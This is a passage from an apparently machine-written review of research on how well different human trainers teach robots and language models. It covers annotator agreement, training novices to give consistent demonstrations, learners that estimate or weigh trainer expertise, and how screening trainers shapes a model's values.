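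Clearer instructions can remove some of these differences. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset of safety judgements by 70 crowdworkers, reports that its original definition of a harmless answer was too simple. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15% after the definition was changed. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled 90 items, partly according to whether research had "substantially resolved" a question. Their agreement was low (kappa 0.17). The paper attributes this partly to how sceptical each reader was, which the instructions had left open, rather than to a lack of care.

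### A reward model for each person

The most direct way to measure teaching skill would be to train a separate reward model on the same number of comparisons from each person, train an agent with each model, and compare the agents. Published studies of this kind are hard to find. The closest may be the experiment with the card game Set, which trained one network per person, but on formulas fitted to people's scores rather than on comparisons.

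Liu and colleagues explain that companies can't trace a good or bad model back to one annotator, because their ordinary training mixes each person's labels with everyone else's, and often with labels from AI systems. Pooling labels can also hide disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted about as strong a preference between two outputs when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed, even when the models were trained on every annotator's label.

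The data for such a study may already exist. At one stage, about 20 crowdworkers had supplied around 80% of Anthropic's comparisons, and the finished dataset had more than 160,000, so some people probably contributed thousands each. Researchers could train a reward model on some of each person's choices, then test it on that person's other choices and on pairs for which experts had agreed on an answer. A model that did badly on both tests would suggest that the trainer was unreliable. If the model predicted the trainer's own choices well but often contradicted the experts, the trainer would be consistent. Researchers would then need to find out whether she was repeating a mistake or wanted something different from the experts.

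## What effective trainers do differently, and whether it can be taught

Some trainers may get better results because they are better at the task itself. Others may know more about how the agent learns, choose more useful examples, or be more consistent. If good teaching depends on mastery of the task, a company has to find people who already have it, but if it depends on consistency, almost anyone might be able to learn it.

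### Skill at the task

The plant grower's employees in Sena and Howard's experiment knew the task well, but that was not enough to make them good at teaching it. Familiarity with the card game Set made no detectable difference to how well people taught it. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019), which used software agents as trainers, showed that being very good at a task can even make a trainer worse.

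Their simulated robot had to wipe both halves of a table with a sponge and move a cup out of the way. It could do this by a shorter route, through 23 states, or a longer one, through 31. A hundred agents each practised the task 3,000 times on their own. From these, the researchers picked a specialist that usually took the shorter route and an all-rounder that had practised both. The specialist was much better at the task, with a total reward of 333 against −13 for the all-rounder. Each then advised 100 new agents, telling them what to do next about a quarter of the time.

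Agents advised by the specialist did only slightly better than agents that learned alone, while those advised by the all-rounder learned faster and earned more reward. Beginners often end up in states that the specialist had rarely or never visited, where its advice was little better than a guess. But the comparison involves only one trainer of each kind. It is also evidence against narrow experience, not expertise, since an expert who had learned by making every possible mistake would know what to do in those states too.

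Trainers still need enough task skill to give correct advice. Cruz and colleagues varied how often the advice was right and found that 80% accuracy was about as useful as no advice, while 95% was nearly as good as perfect advice. When the advice was right 75% of the time, giving more of it slightly lowered the agents' rewards. A wrong move in this task could end the attempt at once, so more forgiving tasks probably need less accurate advice.

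### Knowing how the agent learns

A trainer who knew exactly how each score would change an agent could plan a lesson several steps ahead. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested how close ordinary people come to this. Nearly 750 online workers each trained three virtual dogs with scores between −1 and 1. Each dog moved along a row of four tiles with its home at the right-hand end. It started on the tile next to its home and returned to that tile whenever it got home. The trainer had 40 steps to teach it to head home from all four tiles.

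A trainer can't teach the dog what to do on the far tiles until it gets there. The best method is to discourage it from going home until it has wandered to the far end, and then teach it to turn round. The researchers calculated that an ideal teacher needs 11 steps on average, and proved that this number is the same for every type of dog they used. If people do better with some types than with others, the reason must be how people teach.

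Four of the six types mostly forgot old scores, since each new one replaced 90% of the previous estimate. These four differed in γ, the weight they gave to later rewards. The other two types ignored later rewards but remembered all their past scores, which they either added up or averaged. Everyone could see the dog's current preferences, and about half the trainers could also preview how a score would change them. The table gives the percentage of dogs that learned the task:

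| How the dog learned | With preview | Without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Forgot old scores, γ = 0 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Forgot old scores, γ = 0.1 | 47.1 | 46.5 |
| Forgot old scores, γ = 0.45 | 36.9 | 35.2 |
| Forgot old scores, γ = 0.9 | 21.9 | 24.6 |
| Added up all scores | 30.1 | 33.3 |
| Averaged all scores | 26.7 | 26.3 |

The preview made no detectable difference to success (p = 0.42), although people who succeeded needed slightly fewer steps with it. The type of dog mattered much more, and people did best with dogs that reacted strongly to the latest score and didn't look ahead, perhaps because the effect of each score was then easy to predict. Showing people a learner's inner state seems to help them less than giving them a learner that works the way they expect.

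Even with the easiest dogs, people succeeded only about half the time, and took 21 or 22 steps when they did. The comparison with the ideal teacher is a little harsh on people, because the researchers excluded 203 dogs that learned in fewer than 11 steps as lucky, but included lucky runs in the ideal teacher's average. People were also clearly responding to what the dog had already learned. When the researchers shuffled the scores a person had given for the same move on the same tile, none of the simulated dogs learned the task.

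Much of what people know about teaching suits human learners. Chuang and colleagues describe 2016 experiments by Ho and others in which people demonstrating a task added unnecessary actions that conveyed information, while people who only had to do the task did not. Another person would probably understand the extra actions, but a robot that learns by behavioural cloning would just copy them.

### Choosing useful examples

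Aoyama and Howard (2021), in *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, worked out how much the choice of examples matters in a simple case. A motor has to make a pendulum move in a certain way, and the turning force it needs is

force = k × sin(angle) + d × speed

The robot has to find k and d. Two examples are enough, each consisting of an angle, a speed and the right force. If the two examples come from similar states, they contain nearly the same information, and small errors in the forces cause large errors in k and d.

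To measure this similarity, Aoyama and Howard treat sin(angle) and speed as the two coordinates of an arrow, one arrow for each example. If both arrows have length 1 and the angle between them is ω, their formula for the expected squared error in k and d comes down to roughly

2σ² / sin²ω

where σ² is the variance of the errors in the forces. The result is 2σ² when the arrows are at right angles, 8σ² when they are 30 degrees apart and 66σ² when they are 10 degrees apart. A trainer who picks two similar states can therefore leave the robot with 33 times the squared error, even though the examples are just as accurate.

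People rarely find the best examples without help. Aoyama and Howard cite a 2011 experiment by Khan, Mutlu and Zhu in which people had to teach whether an object fits in the hand, and none used the best possible strategy. Cakmak's 2012 thesis, *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots*, describes experiments in which people taught robots without guidance. They gave suboptimal examples and stopped before they had taught everything, but their sets of examples were balanced and they followed some rules of thumb for good teaching.

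Even people who know about machine learning disagree about which examples are best. Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me an Example Like This*, asked 18 people with at least some experience of machine learning to steer a simulated agent to a fixed goal 60 times, choosing starting points they thought would help it learn. Nine people spread the starting points evenly, two chose them at random, and three began evenly, then switched to random ones. The other four looked for "critical" places from which several routes were equally good. Hou and colleagues don't report which approach produced the best agents.

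The same people also gave 60 demonstrations from starting points that the agent picked because its predictions were least reliable there. These agents reached their final success rate after about 54,000 steps of practice, compared with 93,000 when people chose the starting points, and the demonstrations took people less than half as long. Some of the difference may come from the algorithms, because the two kinds of agent used different learning methods. When a path-planning program gave demonstrations from random starting points to the kind of agent that didn't pick its own, the agent still needed about 97,000 steps, so people's choices were about as useful as random ones.

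### Consistency

In the 2026 simulations by Sun and colleagues, uneven paths, grips or timing lowered the robots' success rate by 70 percentage points on average, even though every demonstration completed the task. But scripts produced those demonstrations, so the simulations don't show that consistency explains differences between people. A better test is to make people more consistent and see whether their robots improve.

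### Training twenty novices

Sun and colleagues ran such a test with 20 people who knew nothing about robotics. They randomly assigned ten to a guided group and ten to a control group. Everyone wore a headset and moved real objects by hand, keeping their fingertips lined up with a virtual copy of the robot's gripper. Participants first gave 30 demonstrations of picking up a prism and 30 of picking up a cube.

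Both groups then practised with the prism another 90 times. For the guided group, the headset displayed a tube around the recommended path and showed the movement in green inside the tube and red outside it. Coloured patches marked where to grip the prism, and the gripper turned red if it tilted more than 15 degrees from vertical. A bar turned red when the hand exceeded twice a reference speed. The control group practised without these cues.

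The researchers then switched off the guidance and collected new demonstrations from both groups. They trained a separate policy on each person's 30 demonstrations of a task and tested it ten times on a real robot. A third group of ten people had the same amount of practice but used an existing system that warned them about their speed, their view, collisions and positions the robot couldn't reach. Its warnings stayed on while they recorded the final demonstrations. The table gives average success rates in per cent:

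| Task | Guided group | Control group | Group with live warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prism, before practice | 14 | 17 | – |
| Prism, after practice | 75 | 15 | 20 |
| Cube, before practice | 22 | 22 | – |
| Cube, after practice | 91 | 25 | 27 |
| Two objects placed in a bowl in order | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Grasping around an obstacle, two months later | 48.5 | 24.5 | – |
| Five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6 | 45.6 | – |

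Everyone in the guided group improved more than anyone in the control group on both the prism and the cube. The guided group had practised only with the prism, so they must have learned something that also applied to the cube and to the longer task with two objects.

The experiment shows that people can learn to teach, but it doesn't show that untrained people differ in how well they teach, because success rates within each group varied no more before the training than chance would produce. After training, the guided group's success rates had standard deviations of 8.8 to 12.7 points, which is also no more than chance would produce, so there is no sign that some people benefited more from the guidance than others.

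People gave more consistent demonstrations after the training. When they closed the gripper on the prism, the typical difference in angle between two demonstrations fell from 19 to 4 degrees. The variance of their paths fell by about 85%, and that of their timing by half. None of these measures improved in the control group. Skill at the task can't explain why they taught better, because their demonstrations already worked before the training. They also didn't need to understand the learning algorithm.

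Part of the gain may come from the technique people practised rather than the practice itself, because the guidance directed everyone towards a path, grip and pace that experts had chosen. Knowledge of the learner also contributed, but it came from the researchers, who had tested four styles of demonstration on the learner in simulation and designed the guidance around the best one. The control group had no such help, and during their 90 practice attempts they got no feedback on what a robot would learn from them.

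The live warnings covered problems with carrying out each movement but not differences between demonstrations. Avoiding such problems evidently wasn't enough. However, the two kinds of guidance differed in content as well as timing, so the comparison doesn't show whether it is generally better to train people beforehand or help them while they record.

### Two months later

About two months later, the 20 people in the guided and control groups returned and taught two new tasks without guidance. They had not used the equipment in between. In the first task, the robot had to reach around an obstacle, and each person demonstrated 30 times on the left and 30 times on the right. The guided group's robots succeeded 24 percentage points more often. Robots in both groups used both routes, so the guided group had not simply learned to demonstrate a single path. In the second task, people taught the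 robot to pick up a banana, an orange, an apple, a strawberry and a pear. The guided group's robots succeeded more often with every fruit, by 39 percentage points on average.

These advantages are smaller than the 60 to 66 points on the prism and cube right after training, but the drop doesn't measure how much people had forgotten, because the tasks were different. The control group did much better with fruit than with blocks, probably because the fruit was easier to pick up, and this left the guided group less room to outperform it.

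These findings concern one robot, one kind of learner and stationary objects on a table. Another learner might need a different style of demonstration. People who had learned this style too well could then do worse than beginners, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Shorter lessons and other skills

In their earlier experiment on rewards, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained ten novices in five steps. The novices first learned that equally large movements towards the target deserve the same reward if they start equally far from it. They then learned that the direction of a movement makes no difference, how the reward changes with the distance, and how it changes with the size of the movement. In the last step, they scored random movements. At each step, they could see the ideal reward next to their own.

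After the course, robots strayed 89% less from the ideal path on the practised task (p = 0.013) and 70% less on a new one, though the second gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The improvement in the rewards people gave on the new task is probably more reliable, but the reported p-value of about 5 in a billion is impossibly small for a before-and-after test on ten people. The researchers may have counted all 80 rewards as separate observations, which would exaggerate the certainty. The new task was also very similar to the old one, with the same reward formula except that the robot had to reach a line instead of a point.

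The same group got similar results in an experiment on demonstrations. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) reports that training improved novices' teaching by 79% on practised skills and 64% on new ones.

A single guided attempt may be too little to teach people to choose better examples. Aoyama and Howard had 32 people choose the two examples for the pendulum. During one attempt, half of them saw a score from 0 to 100, based on the angle between the two arrows, and could change their examples as often as they liked before submitting them. With the score visible, the quality of their examples rose by 39 points on average, while the control group's fell by 4 (p = 0.009). The robot's errors also fell, but not significantly (p = 0.062). After the score was removed, the guided group's examples for the same movement were only 3 points better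 than before they had seen it.

The same people's examples for a second movement, which they had never practised with the score, improved by 35 points (p = 0.029). Aoyama and Howard take this as evidence that one guided attempt can improve teaching across skills. But it would be odd for people to apply a lesson to a new movement and not to the one they had practised. The gain could well be due to chance, given several comparisons and about 16 people in each group.

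People can also learn to give fewer demonstrations. In *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?* (Sakr, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), 24 novices used a joystick to teach a robot to get through a maze from anywhere in a starting zone. In three practice rounds, a headset highlighted the places where the robot was least certain, and people gave their next demonstration from the most uncertain one. Before practice, 19 of the 24 laid out a grid of starting points. Afterwards, people mostly used the corners, and the median number of demonstrations fell from six or seven to four.

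The robots mastered about as much of the starting zone as before, so people had mainly learned which demonstrations they could leave out. Sakr and colleagues report that efficiency improved by 140% to 198%, but the real gains were probably about 40% to 98%. The reported percentages are probably ratios of later to earlier efficiency, as in Sena and Howard's paper, because a fall from six or seven demonstrations to four would raise efficiency by only 50% or 75% if success stayed the same.

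The largest of these gains came in a reversed version of the maze, which had 32 points to cover instead of 56 and may have been easier. The study also had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of guidance from that of practice. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, practice without guidance made no difference, but after their first attempt, people in this study also saw where the robot succeeded and failed. Eight of the 24 participants felt they had done worse after the training. One who had cut the number of demonstrations from 16 to four wasn't sure four were enough.

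A longer course taught people how to divide a task into parts that a robot can reuse. In *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability*, Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues had 28 people spend three hours teaching a robot arm to pack boxes, set a table, mix soil and dispense medicine. After each task, they watched a video of the best way to teach it. With each new task, they divided the work into more useful parts (p < 0.001), took less time (p < 0.001) and recorded fewer redundant parts (p = 0.046).

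People with more previous teaching experience recorded fewer parts, but these were not detectably more useful or less redundant. More agreeable people took longer, without any detectable gain in quality. The researchers scored the parts against a checklist and did not train a robot on them. The study had no group without videos, so the gains could come from the videos, practice or both. People probably also got faster because they were more used to the robot.

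### Instructing people who compare behaviour

Instruction can also change how people answer when they compare two clips of behaviour. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied two rules that a learner might assume people follow: prefer the clip that collects more reward, or prefer the clip with better decisions, measured by how far each decision falls short of the best one available.

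These rules can give opposite answers. In one of the tasks, a van loses a point for every move, gains a point for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose two clips each show three moves. In the first, the van drives straight towards the goal but doesn't reach it, and scores −3. In the second, it drives directly away from the goal and picks up a coin, and scores −2. A person who adds up points prefers the second clip. A person who judges decisions prefers the first, because the detour in the second leaves the van three moves further from the goal than when it started, and five points worse off overall than if it had driven straight there. A learner that assumes the wrong rule will misinterpret either person's preference.

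The researchers told everyone how many points each event was worth, so differences in people's answers should reflect the rule they followed, not their preferences. Ten people learned to add up points, ten learned to judge decisions, and ten had no instruction in either rule. Each compared 50 pairs of clips. Both kinds of instruction brought people's answers closer to the intended rule (p < 0.01).

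Better answers didn't always lead to better agents. A learner that assumed people were judging decisions produced near-optimal agents more often with answers from people taught to do so than with answers from people given no instruction. When people were taught to add up points instead, the learner that assumed that rule did comparatively poorly. A trainer can therefore follow the instructions exactly and still get a bad result if the rule is poorly suited to learning the task.

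The researchers then taught people a rule in the van task and asked them to compare clips from a spaceship task with a different scoring system. People who had learned to add up points still followed their rule more closely than the control group, but people who had learned to judge decisions, the rule that produced better agents, did not. This group also reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a new task had tired them out.

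Simpler changes can help too. In another experiment, people saw either each clip's total points or how many points its decisions lost. Their answers moved towards the corresponding rule, even though nobody had told them to use these numbers. Showing the numbers isn't practical for most real tasks, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward and wouldn't need people to compare clips. Changing only the wording of the question is much easier, and in some settings it also brought people's answers closer to the intended rule.

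Such instruction would currently matter less for language models, because their trainers usually compare single answers rather than sequences of decisions, and the two rules are nearly equivalent for single answers. The rules could lead to different judgments when people evaluate long conversations or agents that take many steps to finish a job.

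## How learners estimate and weigh unequal trainers

Teaching people to teach improves only the input they give afterwards. A company that already has thousands of demonstrations or judgements from people of mixed ability can use a learner that estimates how good each trainer is and gives the better ones more weight. The learner isn't given the trainers' abilities, so it usually has to infer them from how closely the trainers agree with one another.

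### Expertise as closeness to a common policy

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, present a method called ILEED, which only needs to know who gave each demonstration. It assumes that there is one best policy π and that every trainer follows it with some amount of random error. Each trainer i has an expertise ρᵢ between 0 and 1. If there are K possible actions, the trainer takes action a in state s with probability

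ρᵢ π(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ) / K

Someone with an expertise of 1 follows the best policy exactly, and someone with an expertise of 0 acts at random.

ILEED starts with a guess at the policy and at everyone's expertise, then adjusts both together to maximise the average logarithm of this probability over all recorded actions. A better policy makes it clearer who follows it, and better estimates of expertise improve the policy. If every ρ is fixed at 1, the method becomes ordinary behavioural cloning.

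Robot movements vary continuously, so for these ILEED divides the variance of the policy's actions by ρ. In the simplest case, where the policy's actions vary around a single average, this multiplies a trainer's squared errors by her expertise. For a given policy, the estimate of her expertise (up to a maximum of 1) is then

ρ = variance of the policy's actions / trainer's mean squared distance from their average

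If the policy's actions typically vary by 1 centimetre and a trainer's are typically 2 centimetres from the policy's average action, her expertise is 1/4 and her errors count a quarter as much. Expertise here means only closeness to the policy that best fits everyone's demonstrations.

A learner can often rank trainers from their data without being able to tell how good any of them are. Suppose one trainer picks the best of four actions 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A second trainer picks the same action 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. These choices fit a best policy that always takes that action, with trainer expertise of 0.6 and 0.2. They fit equally well with a best policy that has the same action probabilities as the first trainer, with expertise of 1 and 0.33. Beliaev and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can disappear if the learner knows which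 skills each state requires and the states have enough skills in common.

On the Square task with the six robomimic operators, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time, averaged over seven combinations of operators, compared with 61.6% for cloning with memory. Its advantage was 7 to 8 percentage points when it learned from one pair of operators with similar experience, 3 to 4 points with two pairs, and zero with all six operators, where both methods reached 78%. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the advantage came from telling experienced operators from inexperienced ones. The two people in a pair may have differed more than their labels suggest, or the method may help for some other reason.

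Chess gives better evidence that ILEED can detect skill. Beliaev and colleagues took endgames from a database of about 10 million online games and sorted the players into five groups by rating. ILEED did not use the ratings, but its estimates of expertise put the groups in the right order, from 0.9207 for the weakest to 0.9329 for the strongest. But the top two groups differed by only 0.0001, and each group pooled many players, so the test doesn't show that ILEED could rank individuals.

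ILEED can also estimate a different expertise for each state. In a simulation with three tasks, each of three demonstrators was an expert at one task and acted almost at random in the others. The best demonstrator earned an average reward of 0.44, while ILEED's policy combined their strengths and earned 0.70. When all three demonstrators were experts at every task, ILEED's policy did slightly worse than they did (0.89 against 0.94). With the human data, estimating expertise separately for each state didn't improve the results.

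### Trainers who are reliable about different things

People who compare an agent's outputs can also judge some parts of a task better than others. One trainer of the mug robot may be good at judging grips, and another at telling whether the mug stands safely on the shelf. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) represents this by letting the reliability b in the noisy-judge formula depend on both the trainer and the comparison. The learner then has to find out which trainers to trust on which questions.

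In an experiment with four simulated trainers, a simulated walking robot earned an average final reward of 259 when it learned from trainers picked at random, and 890 when it always asked the trainer who was most reliable about the comparison at hand. On a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the reward rose from 396 to 756, but the five runs with each method varied so much that the difference could be chance.

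If one trainer specialises in grips and the other in placement, neither is suited to comparing a clip of a good grip with a clip of a good placement. Choosing pairs of similar clips avoids this problem. It raised the walking robot's reward slightly, to 950, but lowered the reward on the pole task to 580, possibly because the learner often gains little from comparisons of similar clips.

The researchers gave the learner the trainers' reliabilities, so these experiments show how much knowing them helps but not how to estimate them. Daniels-Koch and Freedman propose estimating reliability from how much a trainer's answers to similar questions vary, but their first attempts suggest this is difficult.

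### When a cheap trainer is worth asking

Experts usually cost more than novices, so the most reliable trainer isn't always the best one to ask. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that, on each turn, either makes a choice that yields an item, such as an apple or a banana, or pays a trainer to compare two items. The learner never observes an item's value, so it can only learn this from trainers. It tries to maximise the total value of the items it receives, minus what it pays trainers, with later turns counting for less.

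In their example, an apple is worth 8 and a banana 2. Suppose that the learner can pick either fruit but doesn't know which is better. If it picks at random, it gets 5 per choice on average. If it follows advice that is right with probability p, it gets 8p + 2(1 − p), a gain of 6p − 3 per choice. Suppose also that an expert charges 10 and is right 95% of the time, while a novice charges 1 and is right 70% of the time. The table gives the total gain after paying for the advice, leaving out the turns spent asking and the lower weight of later turns:

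| Whom the learner asks | Cost | Chance of being right | Gain over 5 choices | Gain over 20 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 10 | 95% | 3.5 | 44 |
| One novice | 1 | 70% | 5 | 23 |
| Majority of 3 novices | 3 | 78% | 5.5 | 31 |
| Majority of 15 novices | 15 | 95% | −1.5 | 39 |

The expert's extra accuracy is worth the price with 20 choices left, but not with five. The figures for several novices assume that they make mistakes independently. If they all prefer bananas for the same bad reason, asking 15 of them is no better than asking one.

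An unreliable trainer can provide information that a perfect one can't. Suppose the learner knows that an apple is better than the alternative, but not whether it is better by 1 point or 3. A perfect trainer picks the apple every time in either case. Under the noisy-judge formula, a trainer with a reliability of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time if the difference is 1 and 82% if it is 3, so the learner can estimate the difference from enough of her answers. The size of the difference matters when the learner has to choose between gambles, but this method only works if the formula describes her mistakes correctly.

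*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes that the learner knows each trainer's reliability in advance, but Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate it from people's earlier comparisons. Their learner plans several turns ahead. It did better than methods that ask questions for a fixed period and then stop, and better than a version that didn't choose which trainer to ask. In one example, three professors advise on which papers to read. One answers at random, another is right at most 52% of the time, and the third is almost perfect. Choosing the right trainer will matter less when trainers are more alike.

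### Combining fifty trainers

A learner can combine trainers' feedback instead of choosing among trainers. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reused the scores that 50 people had given in the *GUIDE* experiment. They noticed that people often gave very different scores to similar behaviour, probably because their standards shifted during a session.

Pref-GUIDE compares only scores that a person gave within the same five seconds. Becoming stricter over ten minutes barely affects these comparisons, because a person's standard hardly changes within five seconds. Each five-second window contains ten short clips, which make 45 pairs. The clip with the higher score in each pair counts as preferred, but the pair counts as a tie if the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range. The method then trains a separate reward model on each person's comparisons.

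All 50 reward models then vote on each pair of clips. If 35 prefer the first clip and 15 the second, the pair gets a label of 0.7, and a new reward model learns from these labels. Agents continue to train with the new model after the people have left.

The paper shows the agents' scores only as curves. Reward models based on one person's comparisons beat *GUIDE* in all three games with the 15 trainers who had done best on the cognitive tests, but fell slightly below it in the treasure game with all 50 trainers. Voting did better than single trainers' models in every game, whichever group had first trained the agents. In the treasure game and hide-and-seek, voting also beat a detailed reward formula written by experts.

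Voting also did better in those two games than a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons, but the single model did better in bowling. Ji and Chen suggest that pooling the comparisons gives the model contradictory labels for similar clips, while the votes show how much people agree.

Pref-GUIDE gives every person an equal vote, which reduces the effect of weak trainers without identifying them. The voting results also give some reason to doubt that the cognitive tests measure judgement. The 15 people with the best test results make up 30% of the group and cast 30% to 31% of the winning votes, while the 15 with the worst results cast 29% to 30%. If the top group had judged the clips much better, and the majority was usually right, the top group should have cast a larger share of the winning votes.

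### Judging demonstrations instead of people

A good trainer can give a bad demonstration, and a weak one can give a good one. Demo-SCORE, a method that Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) present in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, ignores who gave a demonstration and uses the robot's own successes and failures to decide which ones to keep. It has four steps:

1. It trains a policy on all the demonstrations.
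2. It lets the robot try the task with versions of the policy saved at several points in training, and someone records whether each attempt succeeded.
3. It trains a small neural network to tell states in successful attempts from states in failed ones, and checks the network on attempts by the last saved version.
4. It uses the network to estimate the chance of success for each state in each demonstration, discards demonstrations with a low average, and trains a new policy on the rest.

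Demo-SCORE can find problems that a trainer would easily miss. In one task, people picked up a strawberry from above or from the side, and all their attempts succeeded. The robot often failed when it copied the approach from above, so the method removed most of those demonstrations.

Filtering the demonstrations raised the policy's success rate on the Square task from 79.9% to 94.4%, averaged over six mixtures of human and scripted demonstrations. Adding the robot's own successful attempts without removing any demonstrations gave 88.2%. On four tasks with a real robot, filtering raised success by almost 30 percentage points on average. The researchers built these mixtures to include different techniques, so the results don't show how much filtering would help with an ordinary group of trainers.

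Demo-SCORE can't learn from failures alone, so the first policy has to succeed at least occasionally. The first policy never completed a long task with jellybeans, so Chen and colleagues had to score five parts of the task separately. Filtering then raised the rate of complete success from 0% to 20%.

*Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) presents SPECTRA, a system that scores demonstrations by comparing them with a reference. The reference consists of 30 simulated runs of the task, performed by a script. At each stage of the task, SPECTRA finds which relations between the objects and the gripper stay nearly constant, such as the angle of a peg to its hole. It then scores other attempts from 0 to 1, with lower scores when these relations vary more than they did in the reference. Among 81 successful attempts by trained policies, the scores correlated at 0.61 with the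 average ratings of 15 people.

To test whether the scores help in choosing demonstrations, the researchers had people steer a real robot through 180 demonstrations of each of two tasks, stacking cubes and placing a can. For each task, they trained one policy on the 100 highest-scoring demonstrations and another on 100 picked at random. The policies trained on the highest-scoring demonstrations succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts on each task, while those trained on random demonstrations succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts at stacking cubes and 6 of 10 at placing the can.

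The combined gap, 18 successes in 20 against 11 in 20, is larger than luck in testing would usually produce (p = 0.03). But the researchers trained each policy only once, so one lucky or unlucky training run could account for much of the difference. They also drew only one random set per task.

### Test questions and bonuses

Companies that hire people to compare answers can mix in questions for which they already know the correct choice. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these questions need a clear answer and should look like the others, so that people don't take special care over them. They select the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets they checked, the model's choice matched the human label in more than 90% of the most certain tenth of comparisons.

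They then paid 90 people online to choose the safer of two answers to nine questions. Everyone could earn a bonus of half the base pay by getting two test questions right. For 45 people, the test questions looked like the rest. Those who passed were right on 92.2% of the other seven questions, and those who failed on 81.1%. For the other 45, the same two questions included an instruction to pick a particular answer, and the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

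The hidden questions separated people somewhat better, but the differences are small. A gap of 11 points is less than one question in seven, and with 45 people in each group, the advantage over the visible instructions could be due to chance. Everyone had the same chance of a bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made people more careful.

A bonus for passing a test also gives people a reason to do just enough to pass. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues model an annotator who knows the pass mark and weighs effort against pay. As the company checks more answers, luck matters less, and the annotator can safely stay closer to the pass mark. If the company checks n answers, its loss relative to what it would get if it could observe quality perfectly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a bonus, and to 1/n with pay that rises steadily with the score. Going from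 25 checks to 100 would cut the loss by about 58% with a bonus and 75% with steadily rising pay. The formulas describe what happens with many checks, so they don't show which scheme is better with a few.

### When agreement looks like skill

Methods that judge trainers by how well they agree can cope with many bad trainers if those trainers' errors are random. In one of Beliaev and colleagues' simulations, an agent had to avoid moving obstacles. When nine of the ten demonstrators acted almost entirely at random, ILEED's average reward fell only from 0.94 to 0.91, while ordinary cloning's fell from 0.63 to 0.18. Random actions have no pattern, so the one competent demonstrator stood out.

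When most trainers share an error, a learner that measures reliability by agreement with the majority can rate the less accurate trainers higher. Suppose five people compare 100 pairs of answers, and the longer answer is better in 60 of them. Three people always pick the longer answer, while the other two check the facts and are always right. The majority always prefers the longer answer, so the learner rates the first three people at 100% and the two fact-checkers at 60%, when their real accuracies are 60% and 100%. If the learner then gives more weight to the people it rates highly, it makes the error worse.

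Someone with unusual values can look unreliable even if she never makes a mistake. Freedman and colleagues assume that all trainers want the same thing and differ only in how well they judge it. Take the trainer who stores mugs upside down, and suppose that everyone else values an upright mug 1 point more. If she always picks the upside-down mug, the noisy-judge formula gives each of her choices a probability of

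1 / (1 + exp(b))

This is highest when b is 0, so a learner that assumes shared values will treat her answers as random. It will then also ignore her answers about whether a mug is likely to fall, though she may be the best judge of that.

Test questions with checked answers can show whether a trainer is right about matters of fact. But if a company takes the answers from a reward model trained on people's choices, those answers may contain the errors most people make. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts check the questions as well.

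Demo-SCORE depends less on majority opinion because it rates a demonstration by whether the robot succeeds. However, the robot may fail with a sound technique because only one trainer used it and the first policy had too few examples to learn it. The filter would then discard that technique. SPECTRA also gives a low score to any good technique missing from its reference. Genua and colleagues point out that if a can's label always faced the user in the reference, the system would treat this as a requirement. A quality filter can therefore also remove behavior that some trainers want.

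## How the choice of trainers shapes an agent's values

A company that trains a language model has to choose whom to hire as trainers, whose judgements to discard and how to combine the rest. Careful people often want different things from a model, so these choices affect whose values it learns as well as the quality of its training.

### Hiring people who agree with the researchers

*Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired 40 contractors through online platforms to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs themselves, then checked how often each applicant agreed with them. They also scored the applicants' written example answers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they looked for at least 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking and an average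 score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but made the final choice subjectively.

Screening labellers for agreement is common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) names agreement with experts and with other labellers as the two standard criteria. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes researchers who choose the labellers with the highest agreement to be "super raters".

Such a test can strongly favour applicants who share the researchers' tastes. Suppose all applicants are equally careful. Half share the researchers' tastes and agree with them on 80% of comparisons, while the other half agree on 65%. If the test has 20 comparisons and a pass mark of 75%, about 80% of the first half pass and 25% of the second, so 77% of the people hired share the researchers' tastes. Lengthening the test to 100 comparisons, which would normally be considered an improvement, raises that figure to about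 98%.

OpenAI's screening may have had a much weaker effect, since the labellers who passed agreed with each other no more often than those who hadn't taken the test. OpenAI also had good reason to screen, because it needed people who would notice sensitive content.

### Differences between people and between groups

How much the choice of trainers matters depends on how much people differ. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models, often about their values or a controversial subject. Each conversation began with answers from up to four models, which people rated from "terrible" to "perfect". No model suited everyone. In the American sample, even the most popular model was rated highest only 45% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

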